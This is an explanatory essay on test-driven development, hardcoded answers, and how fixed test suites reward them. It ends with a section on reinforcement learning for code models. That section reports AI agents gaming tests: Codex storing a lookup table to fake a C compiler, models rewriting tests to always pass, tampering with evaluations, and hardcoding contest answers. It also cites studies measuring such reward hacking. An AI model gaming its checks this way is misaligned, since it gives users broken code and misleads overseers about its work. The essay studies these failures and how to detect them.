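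The line joins the first `length` characters, a line break and the rest of the text. By Martin's original list, a simpler transformation would have worked, although he states that none would. He could have put an `if` in front of the old constant to return the second answer. That splits a path, which is sixth on the list, while calling a function is eleventh. The revised list rules this out only if the new `if` counts as another case. A few steps later, Martin adds an `if` with a stored answer inside an existing branch and classes it as splitting a path.

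The rest of the exercise repeats the pattern. "verylongword" with a limit of 4 needs two breaks, so Martin has the function call itself on the remaining text. He then brings back "word word", adds a branch for texts with a space, and returns the fixed text "word\nword" from it. Another assertion, that "wrap here" becomes "wrap\nhere", removes this constant too. A test with three words makes the branch recursive, and two more settle which space to use: the last one within the limit, or the one just after it. Leaving out the checks for invalid input, the result is roughly this:

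```
def wrap(s, length):
    if len(s) <= length:
        return s
    space = s.rfind(" ", 0, length + 1)
    if space >= 0:
        return s[:space] + "\n" + wrap(s[space + 1:], length)
    return s[:length] + "\n" + wrap(s[length:], length)
```

The `rfind` call finds the last space in the first `length + 1` characters, or returns -1 if there is none. This function also passes the test that stopped the first attempt.

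Martin therefore hardcoded an answer twice on the successful route, and both times he had to remove it to pass the next assertion. He got past the dead end mainly by postponing one test and thinking of an easier one. He could tell from the ranking when to look for an easier test, but he had to come up with "longword" himself.

Martin also used knowledge that wasn't in the tests. In July 2013 a reader, Morris, pointed out in *Advanced TDD Word Wrap Example* (2013) that no test in another of Martin's word wrap demonstrations required the search for a space to respect the limit. Martin accepted the point but defended the code, replying that passing a test "is not a blind operation" and that a programmer who knows the requirements shouldn't write something that contradicts them. He distinguished logically incomplete steps, which TDD permits, from steps the programmer knows to be logically incorrect.

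The distinction is hard to apply to `return "long\nword"`. Martin knew this line was wrong for every other long word, and it counts as incomplete only because he intended to finish it.

### Attempts to make the ranking precise

Martin thinks his list almost certainly leaves out some transformations, probably includes some wrong ones, and is unlikely to be in the right order. The order should follow "some notion of 'complexity'", but he has no idea whether anyone can measure it. He describes the transformations as informal at best and calls a formal version the holy grail. After the Fibonacci exercise, he added that the order probably depends on the programming language, because Java handles loops better than recursion.

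Micah Martin (2012), in *Transformation Priority Premise Applied*, had already tried to quantify an earlier version of the list. He gave each piece of code a weight, from 1 for a constant and 2 for a variable up to 5 for a loop and 6 for an assignment, with lower totals being better. He then compared two programs that work out which coins make up a sum of money. His own program, which avoided conditions, loops and assignments, totalled 42, while a colleague's, which used two nested loops and several assignments, totalled 38. The style that the list discourages had scored better by his own measure, and he wondered whether the order was right.

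A bigger problem for anyone who wants to discourage stored answers is that his scoring counts a named list as one variable, with a penalty of 2, however many values it holds. A list of the right coins for every tested sum, plus a function call to look up the answer, would have a total penalty of less than 10.

*Test-Driven Synthesis* (2014), by Perelman, Gulwani and colleagues, describes software that writes programs and has this preference built in. Martin's word wrap inspired the software. A user supplies examples of inputs and outputs in order of difficulty. When the current program fails an example, the software tries replacing one part of the program at a time, starting with the smallest replacements. It may add a branch only after it has failed to find a solution without one. The researchers included this restriction to stop the software from creating a separate branch for each example.

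With this method, the software can produce a word wrap program from 24 examples. The order of the examples matters, as it did for Martin, and with a bad order the software may find no program. If a table is the right solution, as for the full names of conferences, the user has to declare the function a "lookup", and the software then stores the answers. A restriction on branches can thus partly replace a programmer's dislike of special cases. But Perelman and colleagues guarantee only that a finished program satisfies the examples, and leave the user to judge whether it does what he or she wanted.

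### Whether the steps amount to a proof

Martin ends his article by suggesting that the sequence of steps a programmer takes to pass a set of tests might be a proof that the program is correct, if the tests describe the program's desired behaviour and the programmer passes each one using formally defined transformations and refactorings.

His own example shows why it isn't. After the step for 8, the prime-factors function gives the right answer for every number from 1 to 8. Martin reached that point one test at a time, using only changes on his list. If he had stopped there, he would have had a complete sequence of tests and transformations for a function that treats 9 as prime. Defining the transformations formally wouldn't help, because a transformation changes what the code does, and its definition doesn't ensure that the new behaviour is right for untested inputs. The sequence proves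 only that the function passes its tests, which running the tests would also show.

The finished function has a short proof of correctness that uses none of the tests. Each time the code adds a divisor to the list, it also divides `n` by that divisor, so the product of the listed factors and the current `n` always equals the original number. The loop must end, because the divisor keeps growing until it reaches a factor of whatever is left. When the loop ends, `n` is 1, so the listed factors multiply to the original number. Each factor is prime because the code has already divided out every smaller one. This proof covers every input, but it requires a general statement of what the function should do.

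*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, as an exception, that tests can amount to a proof if a function has only a limited set of possible inputs and the programmer tests them all. Neither prime factors nor word wrap has such a limited set of inputs.

Martin later withdrew his claim to a formal proof. In a talk transcribed in *Robert Martin on TDD proof* (Schwarz, 2018), he says that TDD provides the kind of proof scientists rely on, in which experiments can refute a theory but never establish it. Mark Seemann, who reversed Martin's premise to look for missing tests, takes a similar view in *How do you know that your code works?* (2025). He treats a passing test as a failed attempt to show that the code is wrong.

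The comparison with science is fair if somebody is trying to refute the code. In CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer describes a case in which nobody was. At his first company, he had to evaluate a system from an outside contractor. The contract specified 15 test cases, and the program handled all of them perfectly but did little else. The company had to pay because the program met the agreed criteria, but it gave its later projects to someone else.

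## Seemann's restaurant and a Fibonacci exercise: wrong code written to expose missing tests

Meyer's contractor delivered a program that did little more than pass its 15 agreed tests. Mark Seemann, a Danish programmer, writes such programs on purpose. He rewrites working code to be wrong but still pass every test, and whenever he succeeds, he concludes that a test is missing. He described this "Devil's Advocate" technique on his ploeh blog in October 2019, comparing it to a Scandinavian saying about reading a text "like the devil reads the Bible", which means studying it closely in order to subvert it.

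In TDD, the programmer writes the wrong code first and then replaces it with general code. When Seemann reviews someone's tests, he often does the reverse, replacing existing general code with something cruder to see whether the tests fail.

### Six wrong versions of a booking function

Seemann's example decides whether a restaurant can accept a booking. He writes it in C#. In Python, with each existing reservation reduced to a number of seats, it would look like this:

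```
def can_accept(capacity, reservations, quantity):
    reserved = sum(reservations)
    if capacity < reserved + quantity:
        return False
    return True
```

Seemann starts with two tests of a restaurant with ten seats. With no reservations, it should accept a party of four. With one reservation for seven, it should reject a party of four. Together the tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool reports 100%.

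Seemann then changes `<` to `<=`, so that the restaurant turns away a party that would exactly fill it. Both tests still pass, and coverage is still 100%. Programmers often make this mistake by accident, and a mutation testing tool could also have produced it. Such a tool puts small deliberate faults into a program and reports the share that the tests detect, called the mutation score. Most of Seemann's later versions are bigger changes, which he can think of because he knows what the tests contain:

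| Version | The function accepts a party if | Test that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reserved + quantity < capacity` | Nothing reserved, party of 10: accept |
| 2 | `quantity == 10` | Nothing reserved, party of 4: accept |
| 3 | `len(reservations) == 0` | 4 seats reserved, party of 4: accept |
| 4 | `reserved != 7` | 8 seats reserved, party of 4: reject |
| 5 | `reserved < 7` | 6 seats reserved, party of 5: reject |
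| 6 | `reserved + quantity < 11` | Capacity of 1, 1 seat reserved, party of 1: reject |

Version 2 could pass only because Seemann had responded to version 1 by changing the party in the first test from four to ten instead of adding a new case. Ten was then the only party size the tests required the restaurant to accept, so a function that accepted only parties of ten could pass. Version 2 failed once he restored the party of four alongside the ten.

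Versions 4 and 5 both rely on the 7 in the second test. Version 4 fails when Seemann adds a test that expects a rejection with eight seats already reserved. Version 5 passes that test but still ignores the size of the new party, so Seemann adds several rejection tests that also vary the party size, and three of them fail. Version 6 adds the party size to the number of reserved seats. It passes with a fixed limit because every restaurant in the tests so far has ten seats.

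The wrong versions move towards the right one as the tests multiply, which reminds Seemann of Martin's list of transformations in reverse. He thinks that at this point the Devil might be expected to give up, but there is a seventh version:

```
first = reservations[0] if reservations else 0
return first + quantity <= capacity
```

This code counts only the first reservation. It passes because no test has more than one. Seemann says he has seen a lot of code like it, from programmers who seem uncomfortable with collections and look for a single value instead. This is his answer to the objection that nobody would write such code by accident.

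### No fixed point at which to stop

Seemann says a reader could reasonably stop adding tests here. The technique has "no deterministic exit criterion", and he stops when another test would take more effort than it is worth. One sign of this is that the wrong code has become harder to write than the right code. Versions 2 to 6 are at least as simple as the original, but writing the seventh takes deliberate extra effort.

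For important software he might go further, and he adds cases with up to six existing reservations to show how. The example ends with a property-based test that generates the party, the reservations and the number of spare seats at random, 100 times by default, and checks that the restaurant accepts the booking.

The seventh version also passes all of these tests. Counting only the first reservation makes the restaurant look emptier than it is, so the function accepts some parties it should reject but never rejects one it should accept. Every test in the post with more than one reservation expects the restaurant to accept. A test that expects a rejection could expose the fault, such as a party of four at a ten-seat restaurant with two reservations for four. The total is 12, but the faulty function counts eight and accepts. Seemann doesn't mention this gap, but it is a good example of why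 his technique is useful. A hundred random cases missed a fault that one well-chosen case would catch, because they all expected the restaurant to accept.

Seemann also discusses a more hostile version of the code, which is correct except that it accepts any party of exactly 3,953,911 people. Even 100,000 random test cases would be unlikely to include that number. He concludes that tests are only a sample unless they cover every possible input.

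A reader named Tyson replied on the ploeh blog that, by the principle McBride proved, a finite number of tests is enough if the function is a polynomial and the Devil can change only its coefficients, but not if the Devil can also add higher powers. Seemann answered that nobody can impose such a limit on real code, which branches at particular values. For example, one test may not be enough even for a function that always returns "foo", because someone could add a branch that returns "bar" for inputs below -1000. He added that he is looking for likely mistakes and doesn't really imagine a malicious colleague.

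Limits of this kind work if the tester chooses them. Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996) describes an algorithm that follows almost the same loop as Seemann. It starts with a program to test and a finite set of alternatives. The algorithm finds an alternative that passes all the tests so far, looks for an input on which it differs from the original, and adds that input as a test. If the two programs never differ, it discards the alternative. Each round eliminates at least one alternative, so the loop must end.

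In one of their examples, the programmer marks four lines as optional in a function that checks whether an item is in a list, which gives 16 possible programs. The finished tests distinguish the original from every version that behaves differently, but they might not catch a wrong program outside those 16. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the researchers' software searches for a difference for a limited time and then gives up.

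### The "evil coder" and the Fibonacci numbers

A programmer can also play the Devil while writing a function for the first time. In the comments on *Canon TDD*, in Kent Beck's newsletter, a reader describes a game called "evil coder". The player writes a test and then, if possible, passes it with a program they know is wrong. If an easy mistake would pass the tests, the player insists on another test, to protect the function from a future maintainer who might break it by accident.

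The reader's example is the Fibonacci function, whose values from f(0) to f(6) are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The player goes through these programs:

| Program | First test it fails | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `return -1` | f(0) = 0 | -1 |
| `return 0` | f(1) = 1 | 0 |
| `return n` | f(2) = 1 | 2 |
| `n` below 2, otherwise `n - 1` | f(5) = 5 | 4 |
| `n - 1` from 2 to 4, otherwise `n` | f(6) = 8 | 6 |

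The player writes the last program twice, first with three branches and then more compactly with two, but both forms behave the same way. For f(6), no simple change to the input gives 8, so the player gives up and writes the real function:

```
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)
```

The player therefore needs seven tests, f(0) to f(6). Two of them, f(3) and f(4), didn't rule out any of the player's programs, because the fourth program already passed them. They are still worth having because they are the first tests that some other simple wrong programs fail. A program that returns the smaller of `n` and 1 is right up to f(2) but gives 1 for f(3), where the answer is 2. One that returns half of `n`, rounded up, is right up to f(3) but gives 2 for f(4), where the answer is 3.

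The game ends only because the player follows a rule that the wrong program may not be more complex than the right one. "Otherwise, we'd never get anywhere", the player writes. Without the rule, the player would respond to a test of f(6) by adding a branch that returns 8, to a test of f(7) by adding one that returns 13, and so on. With the rule, each new special case brings the wrong program closer to the complexity of the recursive function, which stays the same size.

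How many tests this takes depends on how the player measures complexity. The list that Martin's ranking did not rule out, `return [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8][n]`, has 31 characters, fewer than the 42-character line in the recursive function. If the player counted characters, the list would stay within the rule until the tenth test, f(9), brought it to 43.

Some wrong formulas are also as short as the right one and don't get longer as tests are added. One is `0 if n == 0 else ceil(exp(n/2 - 1))`, which raises e (about 2.718) to a power and rounds up. It has one condition and no recursion, and it gives the correct Fibonacci number for every input from 0 to 10. For f(11) it returns 91 instead of 89.

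The player reached seven tests before running out of easy wrong programs, and doesn't claim much more than that. The player admits to dragging the exercise out that far when "in a mood to be difficult", and would have expected three tests based on a common checklist for choosing test cases.

### Exercises for two people

In the Fibonacci game, one person writes both the tests and the loopholes. Programming workshops often split these jobs between two people. Coderetreat's *Constraints*, a catalogue of workshop exercises, includes "Ping-Pong", in which one partner writes a test and the other writes code to pass it. Two variations are less cooperative. A "Lazy Coder" passes each test with as little code as possible. An "Evil Coder" works against the partner by looking for loopholes, which the catalogue suggests as a way to make the intent of the tests clearer. In the hardest form, the partners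 can't talk, so the tester has to explain everything through tests.

An Evil Coder may add as much complexity as they like, which is the opposite of the Fibonacci player's rule. The tester therefore can't win by adding examples, and the session ends when time runs out.

The Carpentries' *Running a Code Retreat* (2015) is a participant's account of a day at a retreat run by Google, with about 40 students. In each of five rounds, pairs had about 45 minutes to program the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. In one round they worked in silence, and one partner was a "lazy evil" programmer who wrote the minimum needed to pass the tests. The participant was convinced afterwards that code can easily pass its tests without doing what it should. This is weak evidence that the exercise improves anyone's tests, because it is one person's impression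 of an unusual exercise and the participant's pairs never came close to finishing the program.

Code Defenders, an online game that George Mason University uses in class, starts from finished code. Attackers put faults into a Java class and score if the defenders' tests miss them. Defenders score for each fault they catch. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them, and a defender can challenge the attacker on those grounds. Under the rules in the University of Washington's *In-class exercise*, the attacker then has one chance to write a test that detects the change, and otherwise loses points.

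### Fixed suites and later tests

That rule holds because a wrong program gives a wrong answer for at least one input. If the program comes first, there is always a test that will fail, although it may be hard to find.

If the test suite is fixed before anyone writes the program, the programmer can pass it with a table that stores the answer for each input, however many inputs there are. But someone who adds a test after seeing the code can target whatever that code gets wrong.

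However, adding more tests isn't enough to produce general code. In F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), a tester asks for a function that adds two numbers and writes a test for 1 + 2. The developer returns 3 for 1 and 2, and 0 for all other inputs. The tester adds a test for 2 + 2, and the developer adds a branch that returns 4. When the tester complains, the developer replies that writing the minimum needed to pass is proper TDD, and cites Martin's list of transformations. Two more tests produce two more special cases. Each new test fails on the old program, as it should, but the new program still can't add any pair of numbers that the tester hasn't tested.

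The number of possible inputs determines how long this can go on. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, functions that return yes or no for each digit from 0 to 9, and testing a new digit rules out half of those that remain. After nine tests, two remain, which differ only on the untested digit. If the developer may write any function at all, the tester can be sure of the right one only after testing all ten digits, and by then the table of hardcoded answers is complete. For a function on all whole numbers, the table is never complete.

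*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) proves a general form of this result for software that writes programs. The software proposes a program, and a checker either proves it correct or returns an input on which it fails. The software then tries again with that input as an extra example. Even with this unlimited supply of later tests, if the software can express every possible function on a finite set of inputs, there is always some problem for which it needs every input as an example.

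Padhi and colleagues also prove that giving the software a richer language can never reduce the number of wrong programs that fit a given set of examples, and may increase it. In one experiment, a tool called LoopInvGen looked for a condition that stays true throughout a loop. It needed 57 rounds of proposing and checking with one language and 88 with a richer one, although it found the same condition both times. The extra rounds came from wrong proposals that the checker rejected. Many other slowdowns in the experiments occurred because a richer language also gives the tool more programs to search through. The researchers got better results by also running copies of each tool with simpler languages and taking the first correct answer.

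### What triangulation needs

Triangulation therefore requires someone to choose a test after seeing the code, and the programmer must not pass that test by adding another special case. After the $6 assertion failed against Beck's `return true`, he could have hardcoded the answer for 6 instead of writing a comparison. The usual description of triangulation includes the second example but doesn't state that the programmer must avoid special-casing it.

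Refusing to write special cases isn't enough without a later test either. A factorial function containing only `return n` has no special cases, but it passes its tests until someone adds one for `factorial(3)`.

Later tests and a limit on special cases push a programmer to look for a general rule, but that rule may be wrong, and a wrong rule lasts until somebody tests an input where it fails. For example, the formula with e fits the first eleven Fibonacci numbers but is incorrect, and it takes a twelfth test to show this.

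Beck's factorial needed neither condition, because he already knew the rule. The conditions matter most when the implementer doesn't know the rule or has no interest in finding it. F# for Fun and Profit's *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell* describes an interview question about writing a function to convert "aaaabbbcca" into a list of letters with the length of each run. One popular answer returned the list for "aaaabbbcca" whatever the input, which met every requirement stated in the question.

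In one experiment, the program-writing software of Perelman and colleagues, which limits new branches, was also given new tests after its attempts. It played Pex4Fun, a game in which the player sees a few examples of a secret function and tries to write it. After each attempt, a tool called Pex compares the player's code with a correct reference solution and produces an input on which the two disagree. Perelman and colleagues consider this a purer form of TDD than usual, because the player doesn't know the function and so can't write code with the answer in mind.

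The software had at most seven attempts at each of 172 randomly chosen puzzles, and solved 60 with the tests Pex generated. The researchers didn't try the game without the limit on branches, so the result doesn't show how much the limit helped. Many of the failures happened for reasons unrelated to special cases, such as puzzles that needed operations the software didn't have or kinds of loop it couldn't build.

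For another 12 puzzles, the software didn't find the function from Pex's tests but succeeded when the researchers wrote a sequence of examples by hand. Small changes to the order of those examples did little harm, but larger ones often made the software much slower or caused it to fail. Any input where a program differed from the reference solution was enough for Pex to show that the program was wrong, but that input wasn't necessarily a good next step towards the right program.

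## A reinforcement-learning episode graded by a fixed test suite

In Pex4Fun, every wrong program led to a new test. In reinforcement learning, developers usually choose the tests in advance. Nobody looks at the program and adds a test that it fails, and nothing limits the number of special cases, so both conditions for triangulation are missing.

### From the task to the reward

Suppose the task is to write a factorial function, and the prompt includes three tests: `factorial(1)` equals 1, `factorial(2)` equals 2 and `factorial(3)` equals 6. The training software has the model answer this prompt several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ, and each one counts as a separate episode. Some answers may use recursion or a loop. Others may store the tested values:

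```
def factorial(n):
    return {1: 1, 2: 2, 3: 6}[n]
```

The software then runs the tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a minimal function for this step. It saves the model's program and the tests in a temporary folder, runs them with a standard testing tool, and gives a reward of 0 if they take longer than three seconds. Otherwise the last line decides the reward:

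```
return 1.0 if result.returncode == 0 else 0.0
```

A return code of 0 means that every test passed. The function never examines how the program gets its answers.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula. For a program C and a test suite T, made up of inputs I and expected outputs O, the reward is

```
R(C, T) = 1  if C returns O for input I, for every pair (I, O) in T
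          0  otherwise
```

The formula assumes an "ideal" test suite. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) explains that this means a complete suite with trustworthy expected outputs, without which the reward is unreliable. No finite list of factorial examples is complete in this sense.

Developers often take the tests from existing software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one such method. The team automatically collects changes that programmers made to public projects in response to reported problems, and separates each change into the fix and its tests. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and gives the model the problem report. The team uses a test suite only if it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code.

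This check resembles the red and green phases of TDD. It shows that the tests distinguish the old program from the repaired one, but not whether they would catch incorrect programs a model writes later.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at writing a factorial function. Two work for any valid input, three return stored answers, and three fail a test. The five that pass get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625.

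One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the mean for the group. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make programs like those that scored above the mean more likely and programs like those below it less likely. GRPO usually divides each difference from the mean by the spread of the rewards, which changes the difference's size but not its sign.

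Suppose someone reads the programs and adds a test that `factorial(4)` equals 24. The programs that return stored answers fail it, and the mean falls to 2/8, or 0.25.

| Programs | Reward with three tests | Difference from mean | Reward with the later test | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 general | 1 | +0.375 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 3 hardcoded | 1 | +0.375 | 0 | -0.25 |
| 3 failing | 0 | -0.625 | 0 | -0.25 |

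With the original three tests, the update reinforces hardcoded and general programs equally. If repeated updates raised the chances of both kinds by the same factor until the model stopped writing programs that fail, 40% of its programs would be general and 60% hardcoded. Every attempt would then earn a reward of 1, so every difference from the mean would be 0 and this task would stop changing the model. In real training, the result would be less exact because updates from other tasks affect the same weights.

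The later test works here only because two of the eight programs are general. If all eight had stored the answers, all would fail it, the mean reward would be 0, and there would again be no difference to learn from. A programmer who sees a constant fail can write something new, but GRPO can only reinforce what the model has already produced, so it could not favor a general program until one appeared among the samples.

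Some developers instead reward the share of tests passed, rather than requiring every test to pass. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) includes a version that gives harder tests more weight. A table of hardcoded answers earns nothing under the all-or-nothing rule until it covers every test. With a pass-rate reward, each stored answer earns something by itself, and in the weighted version the answers to the hardest tests earn the most.

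### Differences from a TDD cycle

| | TDD cycle | Episode with a fixed test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The programmer | Other people or software |
| When | One at a time, between changes to the code | Before the attempt |
| Who reads the code | The programmer, who has to extend it | Usually nobody |
| What follows a pass | Refactoring, then the next item on the test list | A reward and a model update |
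| What remains afterwards | The program | A stronger or weaker tendency to write such programs |

An episode can look like TDD. A coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) may write code, run the tests, read the errors and try again many times before submitting. But once the tests pass, nothing requires the agent to do more.

The last row of the table matters most. Beck and Dietrich both argued that hardcoding makes work for whoever has to deal with the next case. In a training episode, the software discards the program and its stored factorials as soon as it has a score, so nobody will ever call the function with 4. But the update has made the model a little more likely to hardcode answers, and that tendency can carry over to other tasks, including ones where somebody needs the code.

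### Evidence from training

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. It is less obvious how often models hardcode answers during training and how often this succeeds.

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to check one model's attempts at its training tasks. The reviewer flagged 30% of them for overfitting, meaning that the code was fitted too closely to the tests the model could see. Of the flagged attempts, 51.6% passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. About 15% of all attempts were therefore both flagged and rewarded.

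Flagged attempts passed less often than average, but this doesn't show that training would discourage them, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and these percentages combine all the tasks. The model may have fitted its code to the visible tests mainly when a task was hard, and a flagged attempt that passes a hard task can score well above the mean for that task. The label probably also covers milder behaviour than storing answers.

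A different shortcut, finding an existing solution, passed more often. It occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed. The team penalised attempts that looked for outside solutions, and regularly had an AI reviewer search recent attempts for new tricks to add to the list. On three benchmarks, the average share of attempts that passed with the help of a listed trick was 28.6% after training without the penalty and 0.6% with it. This reduction came from examining how the model got its result, which the tests alone don't check.

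Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined data that other researchers had used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. The agent learned by imitating recorded attempts (supervised learning), but the researchers had kept only attempts that passed their tests, so the tests determined which attempts it imitated. Rajan ran 873 of the accepted programs alongside the correct fix. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results on an input that the task described, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes.

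One of the wrong fixes skipped the exact path the test checked. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Most of Rajan's examples, though, are ordinary bad fixes, such as a login service that no longer insists on a secure connection. No human checked the AI reviewer's verdicts, and the share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how strictly Rajan combined two AI reviews. Rajan doesn't claim that the wrong fixes harmed the agent, and cites a GRPO experiment on leaky tests in which the held-out difference was only 0.20 points.

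In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a flawed check does to a model in training. The task is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The researchers rewarded it for passing the test, and separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

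Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, having kept every example that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. In the reinforcement learning that followed, several of these models learned to cheat within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero.

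This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can turn a rare trick into the usual one. It isn't direct evidence about constants, because the Qwen model cheated by making the test always return true, and a smaller model changed the target number to one it could reach.

A fixed test suite doesn't correct hardcoded answers, but a model won't necessarily write them during reinforcement learning. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems that allow 26 kinds of exploit, and reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the group had expected. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to apply a trick learned on one coding problem to others.

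### Tests of finished models

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often finished models take shortcuts. None of them involved training a model, so the results show how models behave after training but not which rewards led to that behavior.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers withheld other tests that combined the same features, and measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and withheld tests.

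One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote only identified the input program and looked up the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Beck and Jeffries thought programmers would get too bored to write such a table, but an agent can generate one automatically. The same run had earlier produced a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around Codex ranked programs by their visible score, so it chose the table. No model weights changed, but the fixed suite influenced the choice of program in the same way it can influence a model in training.

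Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues concede that this isn't deliberate, but they still count it as reward hacking. Their headline figures are therefore a poor measure of how often agents hardcode answers. For example, among the worst 10% of runs, the difference between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, but much of that is probably ordinary bad design.

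In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured hardcoding separately. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that ran them, and the agents could read and edit everything in it. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran these after the agent had finished.

In nine of the problems the tests were faulty. Most of these accepted only one answer where several were valid, and others broke the problem's own rules. The researchers reported them separately:

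| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A heuristic solution here is a program that follows some rule and passes many of the tests but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, a program might compute the correct answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones.

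These models date from 2025 and there are only nine problems, but the last row points to a danger in training. If a test accepts only one of several valid answers, a correct program may score 0 while a table of stored answers scores 1. Training on the fixed suite would then reinforce the table. In TDD, the programmer could correct the test.

Hardcoding was rare on the sound problems. When Claude Code did hardcode, it often stored answers for only a few of the tests. Most of those programs failed the visible tests and would have earned nothing under an all-or-nothing reward.

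*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares 13 models with different training on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Software recorded every command and flagged shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and were first trained on the same text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning.

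V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference is too large to be chance. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their later training, so something other than reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. Thaman also reports a higher rate for R1-Zero in each of the four task families, but V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% are puzzling, because each family has ten tasks of six steps and a single shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%.

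The comparison provides little evidence about hardcoded constants, because R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. Thaman's special-casing category includes hardcoded answers, but it was among the main kinds of shortcut for only one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Tests that the model writes itself

During an episode, a coding agent can write tests beyond those it receives, find that its hardcoded return values fail them, and replace those values. This would restore the test list used in test-driven development.

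Some evidence suggests that agents take fewer shortcuts when they can check their own work. Thaman also had models carry out several tasks in a row, each using the results of the one before. Shortcuts became much more common once a sequence included a fifth task. Agents can check the first four tasks in each family themselves, but the grader checks the fifth against hidden data. Thaman attributes the increase to agents being unable to tell whether their work is right, though longer sequences may also be harder in other ways.

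Relying on the model's own tests is a problem because they don't affect the reward. Suppose that in one of the eight factorial attempts, the agent begins with a table, writes a test for `factorial(4)`, sees it fail and switches to recursion. That attempt gets a reward of 1, the same as an attempt that stopped at the table, and both are 0.375 above the mean. The extra work doesn't increase the reward, and if the episode has a time limit, the agent might run out of time.

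More time to revise doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues followed their agents over many rounds of revision, and the gap between visible and held-out scores persisted. For some agents it grew in later rounds. A model may have learned to test other inputs, as Beck does, but a reward based on three visible tests provides no incentive to do so. Adding hidden tests to the suite that determines the reward would provide one.

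### A broad hidden test suite

With a large hidden suite, the developers can choose tests that the model can't anticipate. In the factorial example, they could add `factorial(4)`, `factorial(7)` and `factorial(10)` before training starts and leave them out of the prompt. The three hardcoded programs would fail, as they did with the later test, and nobody would have to read their code.

EvilGenie supports this, since no program with hardcoded answers passed all the held-out tests on the sound problems. Gabor and colleagues report that those tests improved detection only minimally, because AI judges that read the code were already finding nearly all the cheating. But training needs a reward that programs with hardcoded answers can't get, and the held-out tests did well by that measure.

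The held-out tests were less effective at catching wrong rules. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests. The researchers had drawn both sets from the same collection, so any gap in that collection was likely to appear in both.

A large suite can have gaps too. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, which the developers had used throughout, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it had the same weakness as Seemann's hundred random bookings, all of which the restaurant was supposed to accept.

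Zhao and colleagues also tried giving agents visible tests that combined features, as the held-out tests did. On one database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. They conclude that more tests help an agent that could do the work but hadn't been shown what was missing.

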